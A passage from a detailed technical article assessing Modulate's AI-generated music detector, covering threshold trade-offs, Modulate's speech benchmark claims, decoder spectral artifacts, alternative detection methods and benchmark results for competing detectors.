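| 0.1% | 45% | 95 | 42,000 | 96% |

Moving from the first row to the second means missing three or four more generated tracks for each human-made track no longer wrongly flagged. Moving from the second to the third means missing about 25 more for each. A service that only labels tracks might accept the second row, but one that deletes tracks or withholds royalties has good reason to use the third, even though it would then miss more than half of the generated music.

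The bell curves may well be too optimistic. They assume that human-made tracks with very high scores are extremely rare, but the documentation acknowledges that the detector mislabels some heavily processed recordings. If those recordings score as high as Suno songs do, raising the threshold will make the service miss more generated tracks and do little for the musicians most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

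### First place in speech tests

Modulate has independent results for other products. Its *Benchmarks* page (2026) reports that, as of 19 August, its deepfake detector ranked first of 18 systems at recognizing synthetic speech and its English transcription model ranked first of 88. Both rankings come from public leaderboards hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The page lists no music benchmark.

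The deepfake leaderboard, Speech DF Arena, uses the equal error rate. Testers adjust a detector's threshold until its false positive rate equals the share of fakes it misses, then report that rate. Modulate averaged 1.104% over 14 datasets, which means it wrongly flagged about 11 of every 1,000 real recordings and missed about 11 of every 1,000 fakes. That is about half the error rate of the next-best system, which gives some reason to think that Modulate can build a competitive audio classifier.

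All 14 datasets consist of speech, so results on them don't measure music detection. Modulate's *Datasets* (2026) describes material such as read speech, speech sent through telephone codecs, Mandarin recordings and faked clips of public figures from social media. The datasets don't even include hold music. Modulate's *Deepfake Detection results* (2026) reports that the deepfake detector, which is a separate model from the music detector, returns "no-content" for hold music and that those frames are left out of the score.

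The transcription ranking is even less relevant. The Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard scores systems by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the paper that introduced it, also compares systems by speed. A perfect transcription system would produce the same lyrics for a human singer and a synthetic copy of that singer, so a high rank gives no information about whether Modulate can tell them apart.

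Modulate's headline transcription figure, a word error rate of 7.80%, is also an average over only two of the leaderboard's eight datasets, one of company earnings calls and one of European Parliament speeches. Modulate's *Transcription results* (2026) reports a rate of 14.9% on recordings of meetings. Modulate names the two datasets beside the average, as its own guidance requires, but the guidance also warns that such a figure is not a leaderboard average.

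The company is less careful when it advertises the deepfake result. In an October copy of its sales page on benchmarks, Modulate claims to catch "133% more deepfakes than the next best". This is impossible, because the closest competitors already catch 97% to 98% of the fakes at the equal-error threshold, so even a perfect detector could catch only 2% or 3% more. The 133% seems to come from comparing average error rates, since 2.570% for a competitor called Resemble is 133% higher than Modulate's 1.104%. On the same page, Modulate claims 48% fewer false positives than the next best, which matches a comparison with a different competitor, Hiya. The leaderboard result is real and strong, but Modulate's false claim about it is a reason to want to see how the company arrived at the 95% as well.

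Modulate also publishes two different figures for one of its error rates, and this discrepancy bears more directly on music. Testers can calculate an average error rate with a different threshold for each dataset, or a pooled rate with one threshold for all of them. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by the pooled rate. In its documentation, Modulate gives its pooled rate as 1.1%, about the same as its average, and concludes that one threshold works across all 14 datasets. The table on its sales page gives 1.586%. Modulate ranks first either way, but on the higher figure, using a single threshold raises its error rate by more than two-fifths.

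Music genres could cause the same problem. The right threshold for solo piano may be wrong for electronic dance music, and the API doesn't take genre as an input. If Modulate chose a separate threshold for each of the 76 genres in its internal test, customers would get worse results than the 95% suggests. The release doesn't rule this out.

### A test that a customer could run

A customer can measure recall and the false positive rate itself if it has human-made and generated tracks whose origin it knows for certain. It can then put its own base rate into the formula.

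Old recordings are the easiest source of human-made tracks. *The AI Music Arms Race* took its 10,000 from the Million Song Dataset, a collection published in 2011, long before Suno or Udio existed. But a detector may recognize music that old as human more easily than this year's releases, which were made with newer production software. A distributor should add recent songs from artists who can supply their session files, the multitrack projects in which they recorded and edited the music. Some of these songs should have heavy pitch correction and compression, because the documentation lists processed tracks as a weakness. The distributor should also limit the number of songs by any one artist, because a detector that misclassifies one song on an album may misclassify all of them.

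The generated tracks should come from the latest versions of several generators, preferably including one released after Modulate's most recent update. They should also resemble the human-made tracks in everything except their origin. If all the generated tracks are pop and half of the human-made ones are jazz, the detector's results will partly reflect how it handles jazz. *Echoes*, a public dataset hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, addresses this with tracks generated directly from human recordings or from descriptions of them. File formats should match too, so if the human-made tracks are old MP3s and the generated ones are fresh downloads, the customer should convert them all to one format before uploading them.

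The number of human-made tracks determines how low a false positive rate the test can establish. Suppose the detector flags none of 3,000. If its true rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the customer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. After no errors in *n* tracks, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With three errors in 3,000, the limit would rise to about 0.26%. If the rate were 4.7%, the customer should expect around 140 wrong flags, so a test of this size would easily reveal such a high rate.

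Estimating the false positive rate for each genre takes more tracks per genre. Spread over 76 genres, 3,000 tracks come to about 39 each, and finding no false positives in 39 tracks rules out only rates above about 7.4%. It would be more useful to test 300 tracks in each of the ten genres that matter most to the business. Finding no false positives in one of those genres would put its rate below about 1%. The customer should report the ten results separately, because a low overall rate could hide a serious problem in metal or hip-hop.

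Measuring recall takes fewer tracks. If the detector catches 900 of 1,000 generated tracks, its recall is 90%, give or take two percentage points. The customer should record Modulate's clip-level verdict as well as the scores, since the verdict depends on a cutoff that only Modulate controls. A customer that prefers its own cutoff should choose it using a separate batch of tracks and then keep it fixed. Choosing it on the test tracks would make the detector look more accurate than it is. Modulate similarly tells users of its speech deepfake detector to set the cutoff using their own labelled recordings.

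Analyzing the 4,000 tracks, at three and a half minutes each, would cost about $16, or $6 after the free credits. Finding songs with a reliable history would take far more time and money than running them through the API.

The results would also go out of date. Vobile sells a competing detector, and its *Changelog* (2026) lists four versions released between February and August 2026, including one in April that added support for Google's Lyria generator and one in August that added support for a new model from Treblo. By mid-August, Vobile had released three newer versions than the one available in March. Modulate has also changed its detector since launch, and none of the twelve fields in its batch reply gives a model version. Running the same few hundred tracks every month would be a cheap way to notice the next change.

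## Why generated music can be told from recordings

Most music generators finish by using a neural network, called a neural decoder, to expand compressed data into sound. This step can leave regular traces that microphones and ordinary studio software usually don't. A detector can search for those traces directly or learn them from labelled examples of generated and human-made music. It can also learn the patterns of human-made music and flag anything that doesn't match, which is roughly how Pappas describes Modulate's model.

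### From compressed data to sound

Digital audio at a common studio rate has 48,000 numbers a second for each channel, so a three-minute song has more than eight million per channel. Generators work on a much smaller, compressed version of the music instead of predicting each number. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) traces most current systems to two designs. In one, a language model predicts a sequence of audio tokens, much as a chatbot predicts words. In the other, a diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a compressed description of the music. Some newer systems use both: a language model produces an outline of the song, and a diffusion model fills in the detail.

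In either design, a decoder has to turn the compressed data into a waveform. Engineers usually train the decoder together with an encoder, which compresses real recordings for the decoder to rebuild. The generator then uses the trained decoder, and different generators can share the same one. MusicGen, an open generator, uses the decoder from a version of EnCodec, which other software uses just to compress audio.

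### Where the peaks come from

A decoder has to produce many more values than it receives. It often does this with transposed convolutions (also called deconvolutions), layers that each multiply the number of values per second by a fixed factor, the stride. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by researchers at Deezer, shows why these layers tend to leave evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum, the graph of a sound's energy at each frequency.

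A transposed convolution with stride *k* is equivalent to putting *k* − 1 zeros between each value and the next, then sliding a short list of learned weights, the kernel, along the result to fill the gaps. The inserted zeros help make generated music distinguishable from recordings.

EnCodec's 48 kHz version makes a convenient example. Its decoder has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320, so it must start from 48,000 ÷ 320 = 150 values a second. Suppose that the input to the stride-8 layer is constant:

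1, 1, 1, 1, …

A constant signal has no pitch, and all its energy is at 0 Hz. After the layer inserts seven zeros between neighbours, it becomes:

1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …

This is a pulse that repeats 150 times a second, so it has energy at 150 Hz and all its multiples. The layer has created tones that weren't in its input.

The same thing happens to any input. If the values *x*[*m*] arrive at a rate of *f*ₛ per second, their spectrum is:

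X(*f*) = Σ *x*[*m*] · e^(−2πi*fm*/*f*ₛ)

Inserting zeros adds only zeros to this sum, so the formula stays the same. But X(*f*) repeats every *f*ₛ, because raising *f* by *f*ₛ multiplies each term by e^(−2πi*m*), which equals 1. A digital signal can only contain frequencies up to half its rate, which hides the repeats at first. With 150 values a second the limit is 75 Hz. At the new rate of 1,200 it is 600 Hz, and copies of the old spectrum fill the extra space. A peak at 0 Hz now appears at:

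0, *f*ₛ, 2*f*ₛ, …, ⌊*k*/2⌋ · *f*ₛ

The brackets mean rounding down. With *f*ₛ = 150 and *k* = 8, that gives five peaks, at 0, 150, 300, 450 and 600 Hz.

Real decoders nearly always have a peak at 0 Hz to copy. Their layers add learned constants to their outputs, and many replace negative values with zero, which pushes the average up. Each later layer then copies the peaks that earlier layers made along with everything else:

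| Stride | Values per second in | Values per second out | Predicted peaks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 150 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 81 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 161 |

The theory therefore predicts a comb of 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz up to 24,000 Hz, though some are much stronger than others. The kernels could in principle remove these peaks. For instance, eight equal weights would fill each gap in the pulse with a copy of the value before it and restore the constant signal. But a short kernel has a smooth spectrum, so it mostly raises or lowers broad ranges of frequencies and can't easily cut out dozens of narrow peaks.

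This argument does not depend on the music used for training. Donahue, McAuley and Puckette had already seen signs of this in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018), when they fed single pulses to their untrained generator, WaveGAN, using 1,000 sets of random weights. The averaged output had sharp peaks at multiples of 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, the rates of its layers. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, found similar regular ripples when they sent a pulse through a trained EnCodec.

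Deezer's researchers tested the prediction by training another decoder, DAC, four times on three music collections, using one collection twice with different random starting weights. The peaks appeared in the same places each time and differed only slightly in height. A company can therefore retrain its generator on new music without moving the peaks, as long as it keeps the decoder's design.

The derivation covers only simple chains of layers, and for more complicated networks the evidence is experimental. The researchers also argued that their result carries over to decoders that fill the gaps by linear interpolation, meaning straight lines between neighbouring values. That seems wrong for the peaks that matter most, because straight lines between equal values give a constant signal, which has no comb. A decoder could therefore use linear interpolation to avoid those peaks, although it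 blurs high frequencies, which gives engineers a reason not to use it.

### Finding the comb under the music

Music has its own combs of regularly spaced peaks, because a note from a violin or a voice contains overtones at whole-number multiples of its pitch. These overtones are far louder than anything a decoder leaves behind. In *Generalising AI-Music Detection*, Bordovský tried scoring tracks by how regularly spaced their peaks were, but human-made music scored higher than generated music because the feature was measuring how tuneful the tracks were.

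Deezer's method separates decoder peaks from the melody by averaging the spectrum over a whole track. The notes change and smooth out, while the peaks stay at the same frequencies. The method then subtracts the local floor to leave narrow peaks, and keeps only a band such as 5 to 16 kHz, where there is less melody to interfere. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns which peak positions indicate generated music.

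Bordovský also tried a cruder method that needed no training and measured how much energy stayed at fixed frequencies. Human-made tracks averaged 1.56, while tracks from MusicGen averaged 3.36 and those from another open generator, AudioLDM, averaged 4.20. But Suno averaged 1.61, almost the same as the human-made tracks, and Udio averaged 0.80. He concluded that the best commercial generators suppress the artifact. That conclusion was tentative because he tested only eight to ten tracks from each generator, and later work makes it doubtful for Suno. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, trained a model on 5,000 tracks from Suno v5 and found clear peaks, including ones near 8 and 11.2 kHz. Bordovský had looked only between 10 and 18 kHz, so he would have missed a peak at 8 kHz.

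Human-made music can also contain fixed, narrow tones, such as a synthesizer drone that lasts for a whole piece. This may partly explain why a public version of Deezer's detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-made tracks from one archive but 21% of a harder set from the web (Oh, 2026, *ArtifactBench*).

### When the decoder changes

Peak positions depend on the decoder's strides, so a company that changes the strides moves the peaks. This probably happened with Udio. Deezer's researchers trained a model on Suno v3.5 and a version of Udio that makes 130-second songs. It detected nearly all tracks from two older Suno versions that weren't in its training data, but only 40% of tracks from Udio's 32-second version. The researchers suspected that Udio had changed its architecture between its two versions, but outsiders can't check because the company keeps its design private.

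The Udio result supports Pappas's complaint that detectors of this kind are brittle. The Suno result supports a milder view, in which a detector keeps working through several releases and then suddenly fails when the decoder changes. How much such a failure matters depends on how quickly the detector's owner notices it. Retraining takes little time or computing power. Dugelay and colleagues trained their model in under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, but they acknowledge that every new architecture needs new examples.

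Users can also move the peaks without access to the decoder. Playing a track 10% faster shifts a peak from 8 kHz to 8.8 kHz, so a model trained to find a peak at 8 kHz will check the wrong frequency. Dugelay and colleagues put frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where a change of speed shifts the whole comb without altering its shape. Their detector tries every position and keeps the best match. This solves the problem for changes of speed but wouldn't help with a comb the detector hadn't learned.

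Developers could also build a generator without this kind of decoder. Bordovský points out that smoother upsampling, or a diffusion model that produces the waveform directly, would remove the comb of peaks. Generated music need not contain these peaks, which are a side effect of a popular engineering choice.

### Training on both kinds of music

Most detectors use supervised classification. Researchers train a network on thousands of labelled examples of generated and human-made music, and it learns whatever differences separate the two groups. These can include traces that nobody has described mathematically, as well as incidental differences in which examples were collected. If the human-made examples are mostly classical and the generated ones mostly pop, a network can score well by distinguishing the genres.

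Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) removed this problem in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*. They passed each of 25,000 human-made tracks through nine versions of four decoding systems, including EnCodec and DAC. Every reconstruction had the same melody, words and performance as its original, and they stored both at the same bitrate, so only the decoder's traces could separate the two.

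Their best network got 99.8% of its test clips right, using less than a second of audio at a time. Although it had never trained on a generated song, it also correctly identified 99.9% of snippets from 50 songs that MusicGen had made from text prompts, because recognising the decoder was enough.

However, when the researchers trained the network on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually detected almost none of the reconstructions. Simple edits had a similar effect. After pitch shifts of up to two semitones, the original network detected only about 1% of EnCodec reconstructions, yet it still recognised 99.4% of the human recordings. If the edits had simply made the network less accurate, it should have misclassified many human recordings too. Afchar and colleagues concluded that the network detected specific decoder traces and classified everything else as human. It had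 never learned the range of real music, because its task didn't require it to.

For the same reason, they warned against reading such a network's probabilities as a "percentage of AI content". Modulate's vocal score is a percentage calculated from probabilities, so it could be misread this way.

Other supervised detectors have the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues found that several detectors with near-perfect scores on familiar material wrongly flagged more than 40% of human-made tracks uploaded before 2010. These detectors clearly didn't treat unfamiliar music as human by default. A supervised detector may therefore miss music from an unfamiliar generator or flag an unfamiliar musician's work as generated, and its headline accuracy doesn't show which error is more likely.

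### A recording passed through a decoder

Daniel Bordovský, an independent researcher and composer, tested a detector of this kind in *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, which he posted the day after Modulate's launch. He trained a network on about 13,500 tracks, including generated music from twelve generators, and it reached roughly 96% accuracy on new tracks from those generators. He then passed a human-made track through EnCodec, changing nothing else, and the network gave it a 97.7% score for being AI-generated.

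He also built a detector trained only to tell human recordings from their EnCodec reconstructions, and it scored the same track at 99.8%. Bordovský concluded that the general network was also "in large part" a detector of decoder traces, so combining the two would add little. He argued that both detect how a sound was rendered, not who wrote or performed the music.

The experiment shows that decoder traces alone can trigger a supervised detector, but it used one track and doesn't show that the traces are necessary. The network may use other clues when they are available. Parts of his wider explanation also conflict with his own results. He wrote that the network fails on Suno and Udio because it never learned their private decoders, but its training data included music from both, and it correctly recognised Suno v3.5 and v5.5.

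His results for unfamiliar generators fit the earlier pattern better. The network rated a track from Google's Lyria 3, a generator not in its training data, as 100% human. It also rated a track from Suno v4 as 77% human, even though it had trained on tracks from earlier and later versions. When he replaced the network's input with features from MERT, a large pretrained music model, the new detector identified the Suno v4 track as generated but still rated the Lyria track as 79% human. With only one song from each generator, these results show that such failures happen but are little evidence of how often.

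Bordovský's EnCodec detector gave MusicGen songs a score of about 0%, which he attributed to MusicGen using a different version of EnCodec. This seems to conflict with the work at Deezer, where Afchar and colleagues detected nearly all of their MusicGen snippets after training on reconstructions. They trained on nine kinds of reconstruction and he trained on one, so variety in the training data may explain the difference.

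The worry for musicians is that a detector might flag a real person's performance as generated. If a noise remover or mastering tool rebuilds a singer's recording with a neural decoder, it could leave the same traces as a generator.

### Learning only from human-made music

A detector can be trained only on human-made music. It learns what that music is normally like and flags anything sufficiently unlikely. In theory, this works regardless of who built the generator or when, so the detector doesn't need retraining for each new one.

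In *MusicDET*, Han, Wang and Gui (2026) built such a detector with a normalizing flow, a probability model that converts complicated data into a simple bell curve through a series of reversible steps. Because each step is reversible, the model can calculate the exact probability it assigns to any input.

An invented example with a single measurement shows how the score works. Suppose that the brightness of human-made music averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The flow converts a brightness *x* into *z* = (*x* − 10) ÷ 2, which follows the standard bell curve. The log-likelihood of a track is:

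log *p*(*x*) = −½ log(2π) − *z*²/2 + log ½

The last term corrects for the conversion, which halves the scale. A track with a brightness of 10 scores −1.6. One with a brightness of 18 has *z* = 4 and scores −9.6, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely. If the detector flags everything below −5, it will flag the second track. It will also flag about 1% of human-made tracks, because some are unusually bright or dull.

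MusicDET does the same with thousands of measurements. It takes four seconds of audio, calculates the energy at each frequency and moment, and splits the result into a low and a high band. Each band goes through its own flow, and a further flow combines them. The general formula replaces the halving with a term for how much the whole conversion *f* stretches or squeezes the space around the input:

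log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det J_*f*(*x*)|

Here *p*_Z is the bell curve and J_*f* is the table of the conversion's rates of change.

Han and colleagues tested MusicDET on five open generators that it had not been trained on. Its equal error rate averaged 4.5%, ranging from 2.4% for AudioLDM2 to 6.6% for MusicLDM. The best average among rival detectors, each trained on one of the generators and tested on all five, was 11.5%. MusicDET averaged 2.9% on songs from Suno and Udio.

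These are good results for a model that had never trained on a generated song, but the comparison favors it because the other detectors had trained on only one generator. A company selling a detector would train on every generator it could get. Even with only one, a standard image-recognition network applied to spectrograms did better on the Suno and Udio songs, with an error rate of 1.2%. Training on generated music evidently helps a great deal. When Han and colleagues added it to their own model's training, the error rate fell from 4.5% to 0.9% on the open generators and to zero on Suno and Udio.

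It is also unclear whether MusicDET really learns what music is like. The researchers removed all jazz from the training data and then tested the model on real and generated jazz. If it flagged whatever lay outside the music it knew, it should have accused a lot of jazz musicians. Its error rate was just 2.5%, and in the same test with piano music it was 4.1%. That is reassuring for jazz musicians, but it suggests that the model relies on something that recordings of all styles share. The effect of simple edits points the same way:

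| Edit | MusicDET's equal error rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 4.5% |
| Time stretching | 2.4% |
| Reverberation | 4.0% |
| Equalization | 6.0% |
| Opus compression, 64 kbps | 22.2% |
| AAC compression, 64 kbps | 35.9% |
| MP3 compression, 64 kbps | 41.8% |
| White noise | 44.1% |
| Pitch shifting | 44.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. A song moved up by two semitones keeps its rhythm and the relationships between its notes, and a low-quality MP3 is still the same song. If MusicDET had learned how human music is put together, these edits shouldn't have ruined its accuracy. MusicDET probably relies on fine detail in the spectrum, which may include decoder traces or differences in how the files were made. In the Suno and Udio test, for example, only the human-made songs came from YouTube.

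Testing on reconstructed recordings, as in the Deezer experiment, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Han and colleagues ran that test only on the version that had also been trained on generated audio.

The researchers could choose where to centre the bell curve, and errors fell as they moved the centre further from zero. In principle the choice of centre shouldn't matter, since a flow can add a constant to its output and fit any centre equally well. The drop in errors suggests that the scores reflect the details of training as well as how probable a recording is.

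Even a perfect version would give the highest score to the most typical sound, so a bland generated song could look more human than an adventurous human one. It would also become less reliable as generators improve, because they learn by imitating recordings and more of their output would fall inside the normal range. If a generator ever reproduced that range exactly, no method based on sound alone could do better than guessing.

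### Which method Modulate seems to use

Pappas wrote that Modulate's model recognises the "unreality" of generated music, which falls outside the range of authentic audio. Taken literally, this describes a detector like MusicDET. Modulate has not published the model's architecture or described its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the model works this way.

The API's output suggests that generated music came into it somewhere. A model of human-made music can't by itself produce the probabilities that Modulate returns for each window. By Bayes' rule, with *b* as the base rate:

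P(generated | *x*) = *b* · *p*(*x* | generated) ÷ [*b* · *p*(*x* | generated) + (1 − *b*) · *p*(*x* | human)]

The formula requires an estimate of how likely the sound would be if a generator had made it. Human musicians might rarely make a recording as strange as the one being tested, but if Suno would make one even more rarely, the recording is probably human. So Modulate either used generated examples, at least to convert its raw scores into probabilities, or uses the word "probability" loosely.

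Modulate most likely trained on both human-made and generated music, with a wide range of human recordings under many conditions, and Pappas was probably describing the emphasis on human recordings. A detector can train on both kinds and still score each track by how well it matches human-made music, as one version of MusicDET does. A plain supervised classifier trained on plenty of varied human recordings would fit his description almost as well. Modulate admits to trouble with heavily processed tracks, but this doesn't show which approach it uses, because supervised detectors also flag unfamiliar human music.

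Pappas's argument for the method is weaker than it seems. A detector that doesn't rely on the known errors of particular generators should work better on new ones, and MusicDET gives some support for that. But MusicDET trains only on human-made music and still depends on fragile details. Learning the range of authentic audio also doesn't by itself protect musicians from being wrongly flagged, because whether autotuned singing falls inside that range depends on how much of it Modulate put in the training data.

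A customer could test whether decoder traces affect Modulate's verdicts by repeating the decoder experiment on its API. The customer would make two copies of each of 100 human-made songs, one passed through EnCodec and one through DAC, and submit all 300 files. At three and a half minutes a song, that is 17.5 hours of audio and would cost about $1.23. If Modulate cleared the originals and flagged the copies, the customer would know that decoder traces can trigger a verdict and that artists whose tools leave such traces risk being flagged. The result wouldn't show which detection method Modulate uses, because a detector that had learned the range of authentic sound could also flag a decoder's output.

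## Benchmark tests of other detectors

If detectors rely on traces of particular decoders, they should do well on generators they were trained on and may fail on new ones. Researchers have tested this on many detectors, though not on Modulate's, using large collections of tracks of known origin. Scores near 100% are common, but they often fall sharply when the music comes from a different generator or archive.

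### Near-perfect scores and what became of them

Much of this research uses a collection called SONICS. Rahman, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *SONICS*, gathered 49,074 songs from Suno and Udio and 48,090 human-made songs from YouTube. They also built a detector, SpecTTTra, whose best variant reached an F1 score of 97% on two-minute excerpts. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

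F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect precision that misses half of the generated songs has an F1 of only 67%.

SpecTTTra was trained on generated songs from only two sources, Suno v3.5 and the version of Udio that makes 130-second songs. The best variant also detected 96% of songs from Udio's 32-second version, but only 78% of songs from Suno v2. A faster variant detected 98% of the Suno v2 songs but only 37% of the 32-second Udio songs. The two variants had the same training songs and nearly the same design, so it would have been hard to guess in advance which generator each would do worse on.

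Later detectors achieved near-perfect scores on SONICS. In *Fusion Segment Transformer*, Kim and Go (2026) reported an accuracy of 99.99%, but warned that such results may be misleading because a detector could be picking up traces of file conversion instead of anything in the music.

In *Melody or Machine*, Batra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested SpecTTTra on generators outside SONICS. Its F1 score was 69% for the open generator YuE, 53% for Riffusion and 65% for Suno v4, though the Suno v4 test included only 48 songs. In *The AI Music Arms Race*, some fairly simple classifiers matched or beat SpecTTTra on another collection of Suno and Udio tracks, which suggests that a high score can result from an easy test as much as from a good detector.

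Afchar and colleagues at Deezer had seen the problem early, when their 99.8% accurate network failed on unfamiliar decoders. Some extra training on a new decoder reliably restored its accuracy, but they expected there would always be another generator or edit that a detector hadn't been trained on. They compared this upkeep to regularly patching antivirus software. They also complained that companies were selling closed detectors without publishing any research, so outsiders couldn't study them rigorously, a complaint that also applies to Modulate.

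### Three tests in MUSEBENCH

The broadest comparison so far is MUSEBENCH, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains 361,166 tracks, or about 5,300 hours of audio:

| Kind of track | Number |
|---|---:|
| Human-made | 19,903 |
| Generated, from ten generators | 179,224 |
| AI remixes of human-made tracks | 9,887 |
| Altered copies of generated tracks | 143,480 |
| Older human-made recordings | 8,672 |

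About half of the 19,903 human-made tracks are songs from YouTube, and the rest are instrumentals from the music site Jamendo. To keep the styles comparable, the researchers had software describe each track and used the descriptions as prompts for eight of the generators. For Suno and Udio, they reused 10,000 songs each from SONICS.

The researchers tested 11 detectors on these tracks. Two were commercial services, and the other nine were published designs that they trained themselves, including SpecTTTra and Deezer's method of looking for decoder peaks. Each detector received a random 10-second excerpt from each track, which is longer than one of Modulate's windows but much shorter than a song.

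The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of human-made tracks that the detector correctly clears. Plain accuracy would have been a poor choice because nine-tenths of the tracks in the main test were generated, so a detector that flagged every track would score 90%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

Liu and colleagues first tested the nine research detectors on new tracks from the generators and human sources used in training. They then retrained each detector ten times, leaving out a different generator each time, and tested it on the missing one. Finally, they tested the original detectors on human-made recordings uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when neither Suno nor Udio existed, so any flag was a mistake.

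| Detector | Balanced accuracy, familiar sources | Most tracks missed from a left-out generator | Older human-made recordings wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18+Spec | 100.0% | 0.9% (Udio) | 71.6% |
| AST | 100.0% | 7.4% (Lyria) | 20.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.8% | 40.1% (Lyria) | 56.5% |
| ViT | 99.7% | 51.3% (Riffusion) | 59.3% |
| SpecTTTra | 99.5% | 51.8% (Riffusion) | 60.3% |
| Deezer's method | 97.6% | 97.3% (Lyria) | 5.6% |
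| M5 | 94.3% | 96.0% (Riffusion) | 24.2% |
| RawNet2 | 82.3% | 87.8% (Riffusion) | 60.4% |
| Q-SVM | 68.9% | 73.9% (Stable Audio Open) | 44.1% |

The top five detectors were close to perfect on familiar sources. All five are neural networks that analyze a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's energy at each frequency changes over time. On the older recordings, four of the five wrongly flagged more than half. Of the seven neural detectors in the table, only AST and M5 got at least 60% of the older recordings right. Deezer's much simpler method got 94.4% of them right.

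SpecTTTra's false positive rate was 0.6% on familiar human-made music and 60.3% on the older recordings. For a customer whose catalogue is 5% generated tracks, that increase would cut the share of flagged tracks that are generated from about 90% to 8%, even if SpecTTTra caught just as many generated tracks as before.

### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar musicians

ResNet18+Spec caught more than 99% of the tracks from every generator it hadn't trained on, the kind of generalization companies advertise, but it also flagged about 6,200 of the 8,672 older recordings.

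The way the researchers tested left-out generators may explain both results. They used music from new generators but took the human-made music from the same two sources as in training. A detector could therefore have learned to recognize files from those two sources and flag everything else. It would catch every new generator and clear nearly all the human-made tracks in that test, but wrongly flag human-made music from other sources. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the numbers, so success on new generators is weak evidence unless the test also includes human-made music from a new source.

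Deezer's method makes the opposite mistake, because it classifies a track as human-made if it doesn't find the peaks it was trained to detect. It missed 61% of the tracks from Udio when Udio was left out of training, and more than 90% of those from Riffusion, Stable Audio Open and Google's Lyria. Its false positive rate in these tests was at most 2.4%. Liu and colleagues point out that its good result on older recordings may partly reflect a general tendency to classify tracks as human-made.

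A generator left out of training can also resemble one that was included. Deezer's method missed only 0.5% of the tracks from MAGNeT when MAGNeT was left out of training, and 3.4% of those from MusicGen when MusicGen was left out. Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors transfer well between these two generators because both learned from the same licensed music catalogues. For Deezer's method, a better explanation seems to be that both use the EnCodec decoder, since the positions of a decoder's peaks don't depend on the music it trained on. Leaving out MAGNeT is therefore an easy test if MusicGen stays in the training data.

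AST was the best compromise. It missed at most 7.4% of the tracks from any left-out generator but wrongly flagged about a fifth of the older recordings, which is still far too many for a service that removes tracks or withholds royalties.

It isn't clear why the older recordings were so difficult. They differ from the training music in age, source and probably recording and compression methods, and the benchmark doesn't separate these causes. The results therefore don't establish that detectors have trouble with old music in general. A new release from an unusual studio might be just as difficult.

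MUSEBENCH also shows how precision can mislead. On familiar sources, Q-SVM, a simple classifier that uses 14 measurements of each excerpt, had a precision of 95.6%, but it missed more than a third of the generated tracks and wrongly flagged 27% of the human-made ones. RawNet2 had a precision of 96.5% but wrongly flagged 32% of the human-made tracks. Precision was high because nine-tenths of the tracks were generated, so even random flags would usually have been right. With equal numbers of human-made and generated tracks, Q-SVM's precision would have been about 70%.

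Both detectors therefore score above the 95% that Modulate advertises, but neither would be much use to a streaming service. A bad detector can reach a figure like Modulate's if the test contains enough generated music. This doesn't mean that Modulate's detector is as poor as these two.

### Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI

The two commercial services, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, charge for access, so Liu and colleagues tested them on a smaller sample of 4,500 generated tracks and 1,990 human-made ones. Ircam Amplify's detector is made for music. Resemble AI is known mainly for detecting fake speech but also offers music detection.

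| | Ircam Amplify | Resemble AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 98.6% | 89.2% |
| Recall | 71.1% | 64.7% |
| False positive rate | 9.0% | 70.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.0% | 46.9% |
| Suno tracks missed | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Udio tracks missed | 30.4% | 77.2% |
| Lyria tracks missed | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Riffusion tracks missed | 93.2% | 38.4% |

Ircam Amplify missed about 1,300 of the 4,500 generated tracks and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-made tracks, a rate that would mean thousands of false accusations a day at a service the size of Deezer. Its precision alone would make it look close to perfect and better than Modulate's detector.

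The 98.6% precision matches the recall and false positive rate only if 90% of the tracks were generated, as in the full benchmark. In the sample that the researchers describe, the share was closer to 70%, which would give a precision of about 94.7%. They may have adjusted the figure to match the full benchmark, but they don't mention doing so. In a catalogue where 5% of the tracks are generated, the same detector would have a precision of 29%.

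Ircam Amplify might work considerably better for a distributor that receives mostly Suno songs than its overall recall suggests. It caught all 250 of the Suno tracks, and most of its misses came from Riffusion, Lyria and Stable Audio Open. The Riffusion model in the benchmark dates from 2022, and few people are likely to be uploading its output to streaming services now. However, catching all 250 Suno tracks is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.2%, and the result applies only to the old versions of Suno in the test.

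Resemble AI did slightly worse than guessing. It flagged 71% of human-made tracks as AI-generated, but only 15% of Suno's. Resemble does well on the speech leaderboard that Modulate leads, so a high rank there may reveal little about how well a company detects AI music. However, the music test may have used a different Resemble model from the one on the leaderboard.

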